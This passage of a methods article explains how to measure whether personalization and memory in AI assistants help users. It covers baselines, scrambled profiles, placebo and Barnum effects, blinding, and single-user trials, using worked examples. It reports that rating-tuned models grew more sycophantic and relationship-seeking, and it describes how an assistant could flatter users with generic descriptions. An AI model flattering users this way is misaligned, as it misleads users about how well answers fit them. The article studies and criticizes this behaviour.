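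Even the 1.46-point gap depends on how failed responses are handled. The pooled model failed to produce an answer more often than the others, because of a shortage of processors, and participants gave very low ratings to a model that failed on their first message. Kirk and colleagues corrected for this statistically. In their other analyses, which leave out affected data, the gap shrinks to about 0.7 points when they exclude every conversation set in which a model failed, and to about 0.4 when they exclude every participant who met a failure. The gap in first choices hardly changes.

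The two tuned models also differed in training method, as well as in whose ratings they learned from. The individual model was trained on each rating twice, once with the person's own string of numbers and once with a generic string that stands for any user, and some of its small advantage could come from that method. A fifth model could have tested this by running the individually tuned model with another participant's string or the generic one, so that only the person changed.

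Kirk and colleagues suggest that tailoring added so little because a pooled model may already adapt to people through their messages. If so, someone who returns to the same topics in the same style gets the kind of answer that people who write such messages tend to like, and the model needs no record of who the user is. Participants might gain more from individual tuning if they wanted different answers to the same request. Outdated preferences do not obviously explain the result, since 92% of participants agreed that the statement they wrote in 2023 about how an AI should behave still described what they wanted.

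The model with a profile in its prompt performed worse than the generic model. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models and did not optimize the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models. They also did not test the same prompt with an empty profile, so either the personal information or the wording around it could have caused the worse performance.

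### Longer and more flattering answers

Much of the difference between these models was in the length of their answers. First answers averaged 355 characters for both tuned models, 306 for the generic one and 262 for the one with a profile in its prompt. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by about 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters over the generic one would multiply their odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. Kirk and colleagues observed a factor of 1.31 for the pooled model against the generic one.

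After adjustment for length, that factor falls to 1.02, which leaves almost no advantage to attribute to the pooled training. The individual model's factor falls from 1.46 to 1.14. Kirk and colleagues take this remaining advantage as a sign that individual tuning does more than lengthen answers. But the advantage is over the generic model, and the pooled model also kept an advantage over the generic model on the later measures. After adjustment, both tuned models had 1.19 times the generic model's odds of coming first in the final rankings. The ratings gap between the two tuned models halved, to about 0.7 points.

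Adjusting for length can also remove part of a real benefit, since training caused the longer answers, and some users may be better off with more detail. In a long conversation, liking the model can itself increase length, because people write more to a model they like and get more text back. Controlling length in the study design is cleaner, either by setting the same limit for every version or by adding a generic version that writes as much as the personalized one.

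Training on ratings also changed the models' manner. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, and estimated how much participants' ratings rose with each trait, with length and the other traits held constant. The last column is the product of the two.

| Trait | Increase in the tuned models | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
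| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Length (hundreds of characters) | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |

The division is rough because it is based on correlations, but it attributes more rating points to flattery, friendliness and length together than to specific answers. A pooled baseline removes much of this from the estimate of tailoring, because pooled training produces the same tendencies. It may not remove all of it, because the individually tuned model had the highest average scores for sycophancy and relationship-seeking.

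Participants' behavior also matched their stated preferences only weakly. Behavior was measured by which model a person wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and by how much they wrote to each. The top model on one of these measures was also the top model on a stated measure in about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random picks among four models. Two stated measures, ratings and willingness to pay, agreed in 72% of cases. On the behavioral measures, the individually tuned model did better than the generic one, but the pooled model did not. A company with only usage logs would therefore have attributed the whole improvement to tailoring, even though most of it came from pooled training according to the ratings.

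### Another person's profile

A scrambled profile keeps the instructions, the amount of personal detail and the general style of a personalized answer, and changes whose details they are. It looks like the ideal control. The difficulty is that a wrong profile can do harm, so the difference has two parts:

own − scrambled = (own − empty) + (empty − scrambled)

In the invented example, 0.8 of the 1.3 points come from the benefit of the right information and 0.5 from the harm done by the wrong information. An assistant wrongly told that a cook is vegan will give them worse recipes than an assistant with no information about their diet.

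Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured both parts on a standard personalization test, in which a language model sorts news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user's history. The test covered 1,605 articles from 323 users. The researchers kept the trained model fixed and changed the history, and also trained a separate model without histories.

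| History | Articles sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A composite of other users' articles, matched on category and similar in wording | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing the user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points. But the model with the user's own history scored only 2.3 points higher than a model trained to work without one, so most of the drop came from the misleading history.

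Much of that damage came from mismatched subject matter. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the category labels of the six articles, the difference between a user's own labels and a random user's was 8.7 points, or 86% of the full gap. The user's own history beat the matched composite by only 0.9 points. For users whose data was not used in training, it beat a similar user's history by 0.65 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2, while a random swap still lowered performance by 7.9 points. A model can therefore do much worse after a random swap even if it makes little or no use of anything particular to the person.

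These figures measure sorting accuracy, and no user judged the results, but the same reasoning applies to trials with people. *PRIME* (2025), which personalized a model with users' posting histories, replaced each user's profile with those of more and less similar users. Every measure dropped, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the model captures real personalization. The drop shows that the model responds to the history. To show that a user benefits, the researchers also need to compare the model with a good version that doesn't use a history.

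The table also shows that a model trained with user histories did 2.6 points worse when those histories were hidden than a model trained without any. Using the weaker model as the baseline made the user's own history seem to add 4.8 points instead of 2.3. Switching memory off in an assistant designed around it could exaggerate the benefit of memory in the same way.

Researchers have several ways to make a scrambled profile a fairer comparison. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces individual records with other users' records of similar content, and treats random replacements and whole-profile swaps as looser controls. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses examples of a person's earlier judgments to predict how that person will judge an answer, and compares them with the same number of examples from other people. The advantage of the person's own examples was negligible with one example and grew as the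 number increased. This would be expected if the model is learning about the person, because an advantage that came only from having examples would disappear when both sets are the same size.

For the consultant, a fair scrambled profile would come from another consultant who writes similar reports for similar clients. If the user doesn't notice the swap, their belief in the personalization also stays the same (see the next section). Combining details from several people avoids giving one participant's complete profile to another, though it still shares parts of it.

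### Instructions to personalize, without any information

The trial by Akbulut and colleagues includes a comparison with an empty profile, apparently by accident. They randomly assigned people to three versions of an assistant. The control kept nothing between sessions, the memory version received summaries of earlier sessions, and the survey version received a description based on a long questionnaire. Participants talked with the assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days about relationship topics, such as setting boundaries or preparing for a difficult conversation.

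On a seven-point scale, participants rated the memory version 0.80 points and the survey version 0.94 points more personalized than the control (d = 0.67 and 0.79, where d is the difference divided by a standard deviation). But they felt about equally close to all three versions. Closeness, rated on a scale of seven pictures, averaged 4.16 for the control, 4.18 for memory and 4.22 for the survey, and rose by about 0.15 steps per session with no detectable difference between versions. Usefulness also rose at a similar rate in all three groups. Without a control group, researchers would have seen closeness to the memory version rise by more than half a step in five days, and might have credited the memory.

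After the first session, people in the personalized groups agreed less than the control group that they would act on the assistant's advice. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.39 points for the survey version and 0.34 for the memory version. Information about the user cannot explain the memory version's gap, because there were no earlier conversations to remember in the first session. That version had only its instructions, which said that the user's personal context was available and that "very few of your responses should be generic". The survey version did have information about the user, but its gap was almost the same, so the instructions may account for most of that gap too.

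Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the difference in instructions may be responsible. Elsewhere they suggest that people recoil from a model that seems to know them before they have any rapport with it. That explanation could apply to the survey version but fits the memory version poorly. Another possible cause is a rule to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, which appears in the printed instructions for the personalized versions but not in the control's. An arm with the personalized versions' instructions and an empty profile on all five days would have separated the effect of the wording from that of the profile information.

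Most other outcomes did not differ, including regret about sharing information and the number of impossible suggestions that participants accepted from an assistant in a creativity test. Several differences from the control appeared in only one of the personalized groups. The survey group, for example, ended up more comfortable asking an expert for advice. In the memory group, the number of personal details people shared rose faster, and they accepted more of the assistant's plausible suggestions in the creativity test.

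The size of the trial limits what its null results can rule out. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30. They analyzed 992 people in total, about 331 per group, so the smallest effect they could detect with the same power was roughly 0.32. For the daily outcomes, their reported d divides by the variation within a person from day to day, which is much smaller than the variation between people, so the raw numbers are easier to interpret. The average difference in closeness between the survey version and the control was 0.06 steps, with an interval of about −0.20 to 0.32, so a gain of a quarter of a step remains possible but half a step is unlikely.

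Tailoring may well have effects smaller than that. The 1.46 points in PRISM-X amount to about 0.06 standard deviations. A trial that compared separate groups, with each person giving one rating, would need around 6,000 people per group to detect such a difference. Kirk and colleagues could detect it with 530 people because each person rated both models four times.

Akbulut and colleagues also analyzed only the people who completed all five sessions, leaving out 108 of the 1,107 who completed the first. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, which is reassuring, but the remaining groups could still have differed if memory drove away people who found it intrusive and the control drove away people who found it dull. Including the dropouts' earlier sessions would have kept the analysis closer to the comparison that randomization created.

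A trial can also add components one at a time to isolate the effect of each. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a chatbot for people trying to improve their diet. For seven weeks, 81 people used one of three versions. The first sent fixed messages about the user's food diary, the second used a language model to rephrase those messages, and the third also added counseling from a language model. Raters in a separate test had preferred 65% of the rephrased messages, but neither component brought consistent benefits in the trial. Only one of 18 comparisons of calories and nutrients was statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce.

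A trial can only measure the effect of something that differs between its groups. All three versions used the diary, so this trial gives no evidence on whether that form of personalization helps.

### Novelty and holdout groups

A comparison with a well-chosen baseline can still mislead if the test ends too soon. Companies usually evaluate a new feature with an A/B test, randomly assigning users to different versions of a product. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that such tests often last only days or weeks, and their results can differ substantially from the long-term effect.

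An early test can overstate the benefit because of the novelty effect, which *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes as a usually temporary desire to use new technology. Suppose memory raises satisfaction by 8 points in the first week, 5 in the second and 3.5 in the third, and the gain eventually settles at 2. A two-week test would show an average gain of 6.5 points. By contrast, a primacy effect makes an early test understate the benefit, because people accustomed to the old version need time to adapt.

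Novelty effects are easy to miss. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes a program that looks for a strong, steady trend in a feature's daily effect. It flagged many real product experiments, and in most cases the people running them had not expected a novelty effect. The program can give false alarms, since a test that starts on a weekend may show a similar trend for other reasons. The four-week British trial described earlier documented a novelty effect in assistants, as the warmer versions lost most of their early lead in how engaging people found them. The low advice uptake in Akbulut and colleagues' survey group resembles a primacy effect, as about half of the gap had closed by the fifth day.

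The remedy is a long-running holdout group. When a company releases a feature, it withholds it from a random sample of users for months and keeps comparing them with everyone else. The holdout group must receive every other update, or the company will gradually end up comparing an old assistant with a new one.

Memory complicates this comparison because the feature changes as information accumulates. Its novelty may wear off while its usefulness grows, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving the measured benefit flat over six months. A company could separate them by storing memories for part of the holdout group, with their consent, without letting the assistant use those memories. After six months, it would switch memory on for these users. They would then have as much stored information as people who had used memory all along, but no experience of the feature, so an initial difference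 between the two groups would reflect novelty or unfamiliarity rather than the amount of stored information.

### Matching the comparison to the claim

A developer who can test three versions of an assistant would learn most by comparing one that uses the user's own profile, one that uses a similar person's profile, and the best available version that uses no information about the user. The consultant can only turn memory on or off, but can still strengthen the baseline by writing general instructions for a good client report and using them in both conditions. The comparison then tests whether memory improves on a well-instructed assistant rather than on the default settings.

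Each claim in the table concerns the average user and the outcome that the researchers measured.

| Comparison | What differs | Claim it supports if the first version does better |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized assistant and generic assistant | Everything the developer changed | Switching personalization on helps |
| Own profile and same instructions without user data | Information about the user | The information adds something to the instructions |
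| Tuning on one person's feedback and on everyone's | Use of the person's own feedback, if the training is otherwise the same | Learning from the individual adds something to learning from everyone |
| Personalized assistant and best single behavior for all | Whether behavior varies with the user | There is a gain from tailoring |
| Own profile and a random person's profile | The person, the topics and the harm done by wrong details | The right profile is better than a wrong one |
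| Own profile and a similar person's profile | Details particular to the user | The assistant makes good use of more than the user's topic or type |
| Released feature and long-running holdout group | The feature, after months of use | The benefit lasts once the novelty has gone |

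## Separating the effect of tailoring from the effect of believing in it

The consultant who writes some reports with memory on and others with it off knows which setting is on. That knowledge can change the result even if the two versions are otherwise well matched. Someone who expects memory to help may work with more confidence, read the draft more generously and remember the times the assistant got a detail right. A placebo effect is a change caused by the belief that one is receiving a helpful treatment, rather than by the treatment's specific content. In a trial of personalization, that content is the fit between the answers and the user.

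### Satisfaction without any fit

People readily accept general descriptions as true of themselves, which psychologists call the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave participants generic personality statements and told each participant that the statements described them specifically. The participants rated the statements as highly accurate, according to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024). Later studies found that people consider favorable descriptions truer than unfavorable ones and think the source of a favorable description is more skilled. An assistant could exploit the effect without any information about the user by saying, for example, "you like to get to the point, but you care about the details".

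A high score for "this assistant understands me" is weak evidence of fit. A better test is to show each user two unlabeled descriptions, one written about them and one about a stranger, and ask how accurately each describes them. If users give their own description 8 out of 10 and the stranger's 7.5, only the half-point difference reflects anything specific to them.

Seeing a rating before trying a product can also raise a user's satisfaction with it. Online shops sometimes display a personal prediction such as "we think you'd rate this product 4.5/5". In a laboratory experiment, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Effects of Personalized Recommendations Versus Aggregate Ratings on Post-Consumption Preference Responses*, found that such predictions bias the ratings people give after trying the product. Average ratings from other customers had a similar effect. Showing both together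 did not increase the bias, and the personal prediction tended to have more influence. A company that displays its predictions and then checks them against users' ratings will overestimate its accuracy, because the ratings partly follow the predictions. To correct for this, it needs some ratings from users who never saw a prediction.

The dating site OkCupid ran a cruder test around 2014, showing users high compatibility scores regardless of the true ones. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports that users who saw high scores were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as users who saw low ones. The displayed score clearly affected behavior. But messages measure engagement, and the result does not show that the true scores were worthless. To test that, the site would have had to compare pairs with high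 and low true scores who were shown the same score.

Such effects can also be small. Hsu and colleagues had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed with no control setting, a working one, or a "popularity" slider that did not work as described. An earlier study had found that a sham slider raised satisfaction, but in this experiment it did so only slightly, and only among people who used it. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

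### Experiments with a sham AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectation by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues did this with word puzzles in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). They recruited 369 people for the first experiment and analyzed 255, after excluding those who had misread the instructions or solved almost nothing. Everyone received the same 20 puzzles. They told one group that it would get no support, another that software would adjust the difficulty to their errors, and a third that an AI would adjust it by reading their heart rate and emotions through a webcam.

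People given the error-based story had higher expectations of their performance than the control group did, and still rated it higher afterward. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. Neither story significantly changed how many puzzles people solved.

For the second experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analyzed 75. Each person solved 40 puzzles with the webcam story and 40 without it, and half the people started with the story. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 either way. Afterward, they still rated their performance higher with the AI. Those who expected more from the AI tended to do relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28). Since the researchers did not randomize how strongly each person believed the story, this correlation does not show that belief caused the difference.

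Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, found a small improvement in performance itself. In a laboratory, 64 people identified letters that flashed for a twentieth of a second, in 200 trials with a sham AI supposedly active and 200 with it supposedly inactive. They responded about 7 milliseconds faster and slightly more accurately in the "active" trials. Practice had a larger effect on speed, with responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

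Half of these participants had read that the AI worsened performance and raised stress, yet they too expected to do well with it. Belief may not have caused the faster responses. After learning the truth, only 27 of the 64 said they had fully believed in the AI, and the effect on speed was no different among those who had doubts.

The most recent of these experiments found that describing a mouse as AI-supported raised users' expectations, but it found no other effect. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse, 675 times each. The task relies on Fitts' law, which relates the time needed to hit a target to its distance and size. The students used the mouse under three descriptions: no support, "predictive AI", and an AI that supposedly read signals from a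 sensor on the left hand. On a seven-point scale, they rated their expected performance 3.6 without support and 5.6 with either AI.

Speed, errors, and ratings of workload and usability did not reliably improve. The sensor version scored 10 points lower out of 100 on usability than the plain mouse, though whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the test. In interviews, many of the same students described the predictive version as smoother or faster, and none suspected a deception.

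| Experiment | People in the analysis | Performance without AI | Performance with sham AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | 255 | 70.6% solved | 71.1% (error story), 67.6% (webcam story) |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | 75 | 60.8% solved | 61.2% |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 | 611 ms, 89.4% correct | 604 ms, 90.1% correct |
| Von Felten and colleagues | 28 | 5.54 bits per second | 5.57 (predictive), 5.60 (sensor) |

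Expectations rose in every experiment, but performance improved in only one, by about 0.12 standard deviations. The mouse study could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed one that small. Later ratings stayed higher in the puzzle experiments but not in the mouse study. Researchers therefore can't subtract a standard placebo effect from a personalization result, and have to measure the effect of belief in their own setting.

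### The effect of calling something personalized

A more direct test holds the treatment constant and changes only whether people believe it fits them. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023) did this with a machine that supposedly relieved pain. Participants gave saliva for a sham genetic test and had a sham skin test. For one group, the experimenter then turned dials on the machine to match their "results". The experimenter told the other group that the tests had only checked whether they were eligible.

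To make the machine convincing, the researchers first secretly lowered the heat on participants' arms whenever the machine was on. They then kept the heat constant and compared pain ratings with the machine on and off. Among 85 people, the machine reduced pain intensity by 11% in the "personalized" group and 3% in the other, and unpleasantness by 16% and 3%. The person who ran the pain test did not know which group each participant was in, so that person's manner is unlikely to explain the gap.

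The two groups did not differ detectably in how effective they expected the machine to be, so adjusting for stated expectations, as researchers sometimes do to remove placebo effects, would have removed little of the difference. The effect also seemed stronger in people who more strongly wanted to be different from others. That finding was exploratory, but if it holds, some users who appear to benefit most from personalization may only be the most responsive to the idea of it.

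The results for written advice conflict. *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?* (Webb, 2005) used "placebo tailoring", in which a booklet looks personal but gives the same advice about smoking as a standard one. Smokers given the personal-looking booklets rated the content higher, were readier to quit and made more progress toward quitting than those given the standard one. Separately raising smokers' expectations of the booklet also improved their ratings of the content and their readiness to quit.

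Valle, Queen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment*, found that labeling a health report as tailored had almost no effect. All 1,945 participants received a report tailored to their answers. Half read an introduction stressing that the report met their unique needs, and the rest read one describing it as based on research. In the sections on exercise, diet and weight, relevance ratings averaged 3.56 out of 5 in one group and 3.57 in the other. But everyone reached the report through a link to "your personalized report", or similar wording, so the two groups may have had similar beliefs about how personalized it was.

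The closest experiment with language models changed what people believed about the chatbot's motives. Scientific American describes a study, co-written by Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab, in which everyone used the same program. People who expected a caring AI reported a more positive interaction, and those who expected bad intentions reported a more negative one. Part of the difference may come from the conversations themselves, since users who expect warmth may write more warmly and get warmer replies. An experiment on belief in tailoring could avoid this by showing everyone the same fixed, generic answer and telling half of them that it draws on their profile. Researchers could then let the conversations continue to see how the belief changes what people write.

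### Crossing belief with tailoring

A balanced placebo design varies belief and treatment independently. Researchers on smoking have given people nicotine patches or dummy patches and told half of each group that the patch contained nicotine. To test an assistant, researchers tell half the participants that the answers are tailored and half that they are generic. Within each half, they randomly assign participants to get tailored or generic answers. The ratings below, out of 100, are invented.

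| | Told "generic" | Told "tailored" |
|---|---|---|
| Actually generic | 60 | 66 |
| Actually tailored | 63 | 73 |

Tailoring adds 63 − 60 = 3 points when people believe the answers are generic and 73 − 66 = 7 when they believe the answers are tailored, for an average effect of (3 + 7) / 2 = 5. Believing the answers are tailored adds 66 − 60 = 6 points to generic answers and 73 − 63 = 10 to tailored ones, for an average effect of 8. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of tailoring, 7 − 3 = 4, so tailoring and belief together add 4 points more than the sum of what each adds alone.

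An ordinary trial compares only two of these cells, generic answers that people know to be generic and tailored answers that they know to be tailored. It would find a difference of 13 points:

13 = 3 (tailoring alone) + 6 (belief alone) + 4 (interaction)

A developer who credited the whole difference to the user's data would overstate the average effect of tailoring more than twofold. If the developer plans to tell users that the product is personalized, the most relevant figure for the value of their data is 7 points, because users will believe it is personalized anyway.

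The interaction could arise because people who expect tailoring look for it, and so notice a well-chosen example they would otherwise have missed. The interaction can also change the effect of falsely telling people that an answer is tailored. Kosch and colleagues describe earlier work in which good advance reviews led people to rate an unenjoyable game even lower. Similarly, a promise of tailoring might make an obviously generic answer more disappointing.

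With 100 people in each cell and a standard deviation of 20 points, the average effects of tailoring and belief each have a standard error of 2 points, and their interaction has a standard error of 4 points. This trial would probably detect the 8-point effect of belief but not a 4-point interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many people.

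### Blinding a trial of memory

Blinding means keeping people from finding out which version they have. A placebo can look exactly like the real pill, but users can tell that an assistant has memory as soon as it asks about a trip they mentioned in an earlier conversation. In the balanced design, the hardest condition to create is the one in which people receive tailored answers but believe they are generic.

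Researchers can test tailoring without revealing it to users by restricting it to features such as length, reading level, order and choice of examples. They can also instruct the assistant to use stored facts without mentioning them, so that a cook who dislikes coriander gets recipes without it and no explanation. This tests only unobtrusive tailoring. Benefits that depend on the assistant openly using what it remembers, such as not having to explain a project again, need another method.

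One option is an active placebo. In drug trials, this is a substance that imitates the noticeable side effects of the real drug without its specific benefit, so that patients can't use the side effects to guess what they received. An assistant's equivalent would be an answer that mentions the user's details but doesn't use them:

1. The model writes an answer without any information about the user.
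2. A second step adds one or two correct personal references that have no bearing on the advice, such as the user's city or last week's topic.
3. Independent readers compare the answer with and without those references, and reject it if the advice has changed.

For the consultant, the placebo might mention the client's name and the previous report, then offer the same outline it would offer anyone. The personalized version might mention the same details and also use the format this client accepted last time. A difference in their results comes from using the information. The generic assistant should stay in the trial as a third version, because the gap between it and the placebo is the effect of appearing to remember. The SAMSON trial similarly compared statins, dummy tablets and no tablets (see "Running a controlled trial on a single user").

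A scrambled profile works poorly as an active placebo if the user can spot the errors. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalized, generic and falsely personalized donation appeals. The falsely personalized ones consistently did worse than the generic ones, perhaps because readers sensed the message was meant for someone else. Mentioning correct but irrelevant details about the user avoids that problem, though some users may find them pointless or intrusive.

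Researchers should then check whether the blinding worked by asking participants which version they think they have, how sure they are and why. A difference in belief between the groups would bias the comparison. Suppose that 70% of the personalized group and 65% of the placebo group think the assistant uses their data to shape its advice. If believing this raises a participant's score by 8 points, the gap of 5 percentage points adds only about 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points to the apparent effect of tailoring. If only 20% of the placebo group believe it, the gap is 50 percentage points and adds about 0.5 × 8 = 4 points.

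By the end of a trial, people may guess their group correctly because the assistant helped them, which is a sign of benefit rather than failed blinding. Asking them to guess after the first few answers reduces this problem. The reasons they give also help to separate guesses based on noticing the tailoring ("it mentioned my job") from guesses based on benefit ("my reports got better"). Sandra and colleagues excluded 12 people who had brought up the placebo effect, six from each group. If most had come from one group, excluding them could have biased the comparison.

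Even if users know when the assistant is personalized, the person judging the outcome often doesn't have to. For example, a consultant's client can count the corrections each report needs without knowing which ones were written with the assistant's memory turned on. The client's expectations then can't affect the count, but the consultant may still have worked harder on the reports they expected memory to improve.

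### The ethics of deceiving users

Two of the four cells in the balanced design require telling participants something false. Telling people that generic advice fits their circumstances may lead them to act on it when they would otherwise have sought a second opinion. Telling them that tailored answers are generic hides the fact that their personal data was used.

OkCupid's test lacked informed consent, as Hsu and colleagues point out. The academic experiments had more safeguards. Kosch and colleagues explained the deception afterward and let participants withdraw their data, and Sandra and colleagues tested healthy volunteers to avoid deceiving seriously ill people. In a trial of an assistant, the explanation should also identify which advice was generic, because participants might otherwise keep relying on it.

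People disagree about how much deception is acceptable. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76% of respondents would accept a placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable. The American Medical Association's guidelines prohibit placebos without the patient's informed consent. *What techniques might be used to harness placebo effects in non-malignant pain?* discusses advance consent as one alternative to deceptive prescribing. In a personalization trial, participants would agree beforehand that some statements about personalization may be false, and would learn the truth at the end.

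Researchers can run many trials without lying to participants. They tell everyone that chance will decide whether the assistant uses their information, and that they won't learn which version they had until the end. If the blinding works well, participants in both groups believe about equally that their assistant is tailored, so the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the effect of tailoring. This design can't measure the effect of belief, but a user deciding whether to share personal data may not need to know it.

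### Whether a placebo gain counts

One argument against subtracting the placebo effect is that doing so removes part of the benefit, since a person who feels better because they believe an assistant understands them does feel better. Sandra and colleagues note that an 11% reduction in pain reaches the lower end of what guidelines regard as clinically meaningful. The argument is stronger for low mood or loneliness, where the feeling is itself the problem. Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, points out that outcomes in mental health care depend closely on patients' expectations and on how competent and empathetic they think the provider is.

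The gain from believing that an assistant is personalized may well be real, and a trial that compares the personalized assistant with an openly generic one should count it. But this gain does not show that the assistant needed the user's data. The pain machine worked better when people thought it matched their genes, although nobody had used their genetic results. If belief produces the whole benefit, the user has given up some privacy for an effect that did not depend on the data.

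People who feel better helped also may not make better decisions or learn more. Those in the second puzzle experiment thought they had done better with the AI but had solved no more puzzles. Such beliefs could do harm even while they raise satisfaction. Someone who feels sure that an assistant has understood their finances may check its advice less carefully, and a student who feels well taught may stop practicing too soon.

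A developer can try to keep the benefit of users believing that an answer is tailored to them without deceiving anyone. Sandra and colleagues suggest that doctors could tell patients how an ordinary treatment already takes account of their test results. Similarly, an assistant could explain that it kept an answer short because the user had asked for short answers. This explanation is true, lets the user correct an outdated preference, and may make them more satisfied because they know the answer was meant for them.

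## Running a controlled trial on a single user

In an n-of-1 trial of an assistant's memory, the consultant works several times with memory on and several times with it off, in random order. The trial estimates the average effect of memory on this one user over many occasions.

The method comes from medicine. Samuel, Wootton and colleagues (2022), in *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials*, trace its first clinical description to 1986, when Gordon Guyatt and colleagues reported a trial in a patient with severe asthma. Such trials never became routine. Kravitz and Duan (2022), in *Conduct and Implementation of Personalized Trials in Research and Practice*, cite a count of 108 single-patient trials or series of trials from 1985 to 2011, while researchers have reported nearly 400,000 conventional randomized trials since 2000. Doctors say they lack the time,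 and one estimate put the cost of a drug protocol at AU$23,280, plus about AU$600 for each patient. Trials are much cheaper with an assistant because software can choose settings at random, switch between them and record the outcome.

### The procedure

One week with memory and one without would give a difference, but no idea of how much such differences vary by chance. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2024), in *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology*, make this point about trials in which each person switches treatment only once. Repeating the comparison solves the problem. For the consultant, who writes one client report a week, the steps are:

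1. Fix the outcome in advance. The consultant keeps drafting time, here in hours, as the primary outcome and the client's corrections as the delayed check.
2. Divide the trial into pairs of periods. Each report is one period, and two consecutive reports make a pair, one with memory on and one with it off. The consultant's general instructions to the assistant stay the same throughout.
3. Randomize the order within each pair, with one coin toss per pair before the trial starts. A separate toss for every report could produce a sequence such as AAAABBAA, an example from Kravitz and Duan, in which one treatment takes up six of the eight periods.
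4. Blind where possible. At the least, the client who counts the corrections should not know the setting.
5. Allow for washout, a gap in which the effect of the last setting can fade before the measurements count.
6. Set a stopping rule. The consultant will complete eight pairs and stop early only for harm, for example if memory puts one client's details into another client's report. Stopping as soon as the result looks convincing is risky. Five evenly spaced checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 14% chance of at least one.
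7. Plan the analysis. Subtract one time from the other within each pair, then average the differences.

### Eight pairs of reports

Suppose the trial takes 16 weeks and gives these invented results.

| Pair | Setting in the first week | Hours with memory off | Hours with memory on | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Off | 4.2 | 4.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | Off | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
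| 4 | On | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Off | 3.9 | 5.1 | −1.2 |
| 6 | On | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 7 | On | 4.4 | 4.6 | −0.2 |
| 8 | Off | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Mean | | 4.85 | 4.25 | 0.6 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 hours, so the standard error of their mean is 1.2/√8 = 0.42. The 95% interval is 0.6 ± 2.36 × 0.42, or −0.40 to 1.60 hours. The multiplier is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96 because eight differences give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With memory, the consultant may save about an hour and a half per report or spend 24 minutes longer on it.

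The coin tosses allow a second check that makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. If memory made no difference to any report, each report would have taken just as long under the other setting, and the coin only decided which setting its time was recorded under. Eight tosses can fall in 256 equally likely ways. In 56 of them, or 22%, the average difference would be at least 0.6 hours in one direction or the other, so a difference this large would not be unusual if memory had no effect. A trial needs at least six pairs to have any chance of reaching significance at the 5% level on this test, because with five pairs the probability would be 2/32, or 6%, even if memory saved time in every pair.

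The consultant also has information from outside the trial. Suppose that, among users in general, individual savings have a mean of 0.2 hours and a standard deviation of 0.3 (the next section explains how to estimate such figures). This is the population prior. Combining it with the trial gives

posterior mean = 0.2 + w × (0.6 − 0.2), where w = 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.42²)

The weight w on the consultant's own data is about one third, because eight noisy pairs carry less information than the prior. The posterior mean, the best estimate after combining both sources, is 0.33 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The probability that memory saves this consultant any time is about 91%, up from 75% before the trial.

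The prior affects the estimated size of the benefit much more than the probability that there is one. With or without the prior, the probability of some benefit is about 90%. But the consultant decided beforehand that memory was worth keeping only if it saved at least 20 minutes a report. The probability of that is about 73% without the prior. With the prior, the best estimate is exactly 20 minutes and the probability is 50%, so after four months the results don't favor either keeping memory or dropping it.

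Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. For the consultant, 32 pairs means 64 weekly reports, well over a year of work. If the mean difference stayed at 0.6 hours, the probability of saving at least 20 minutes would rise to about 78%. Even if memory truly saved 0.6 hours on average, a trial of eight pairs would have only about a 23% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero.

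### Trends, serial correlation and carryover

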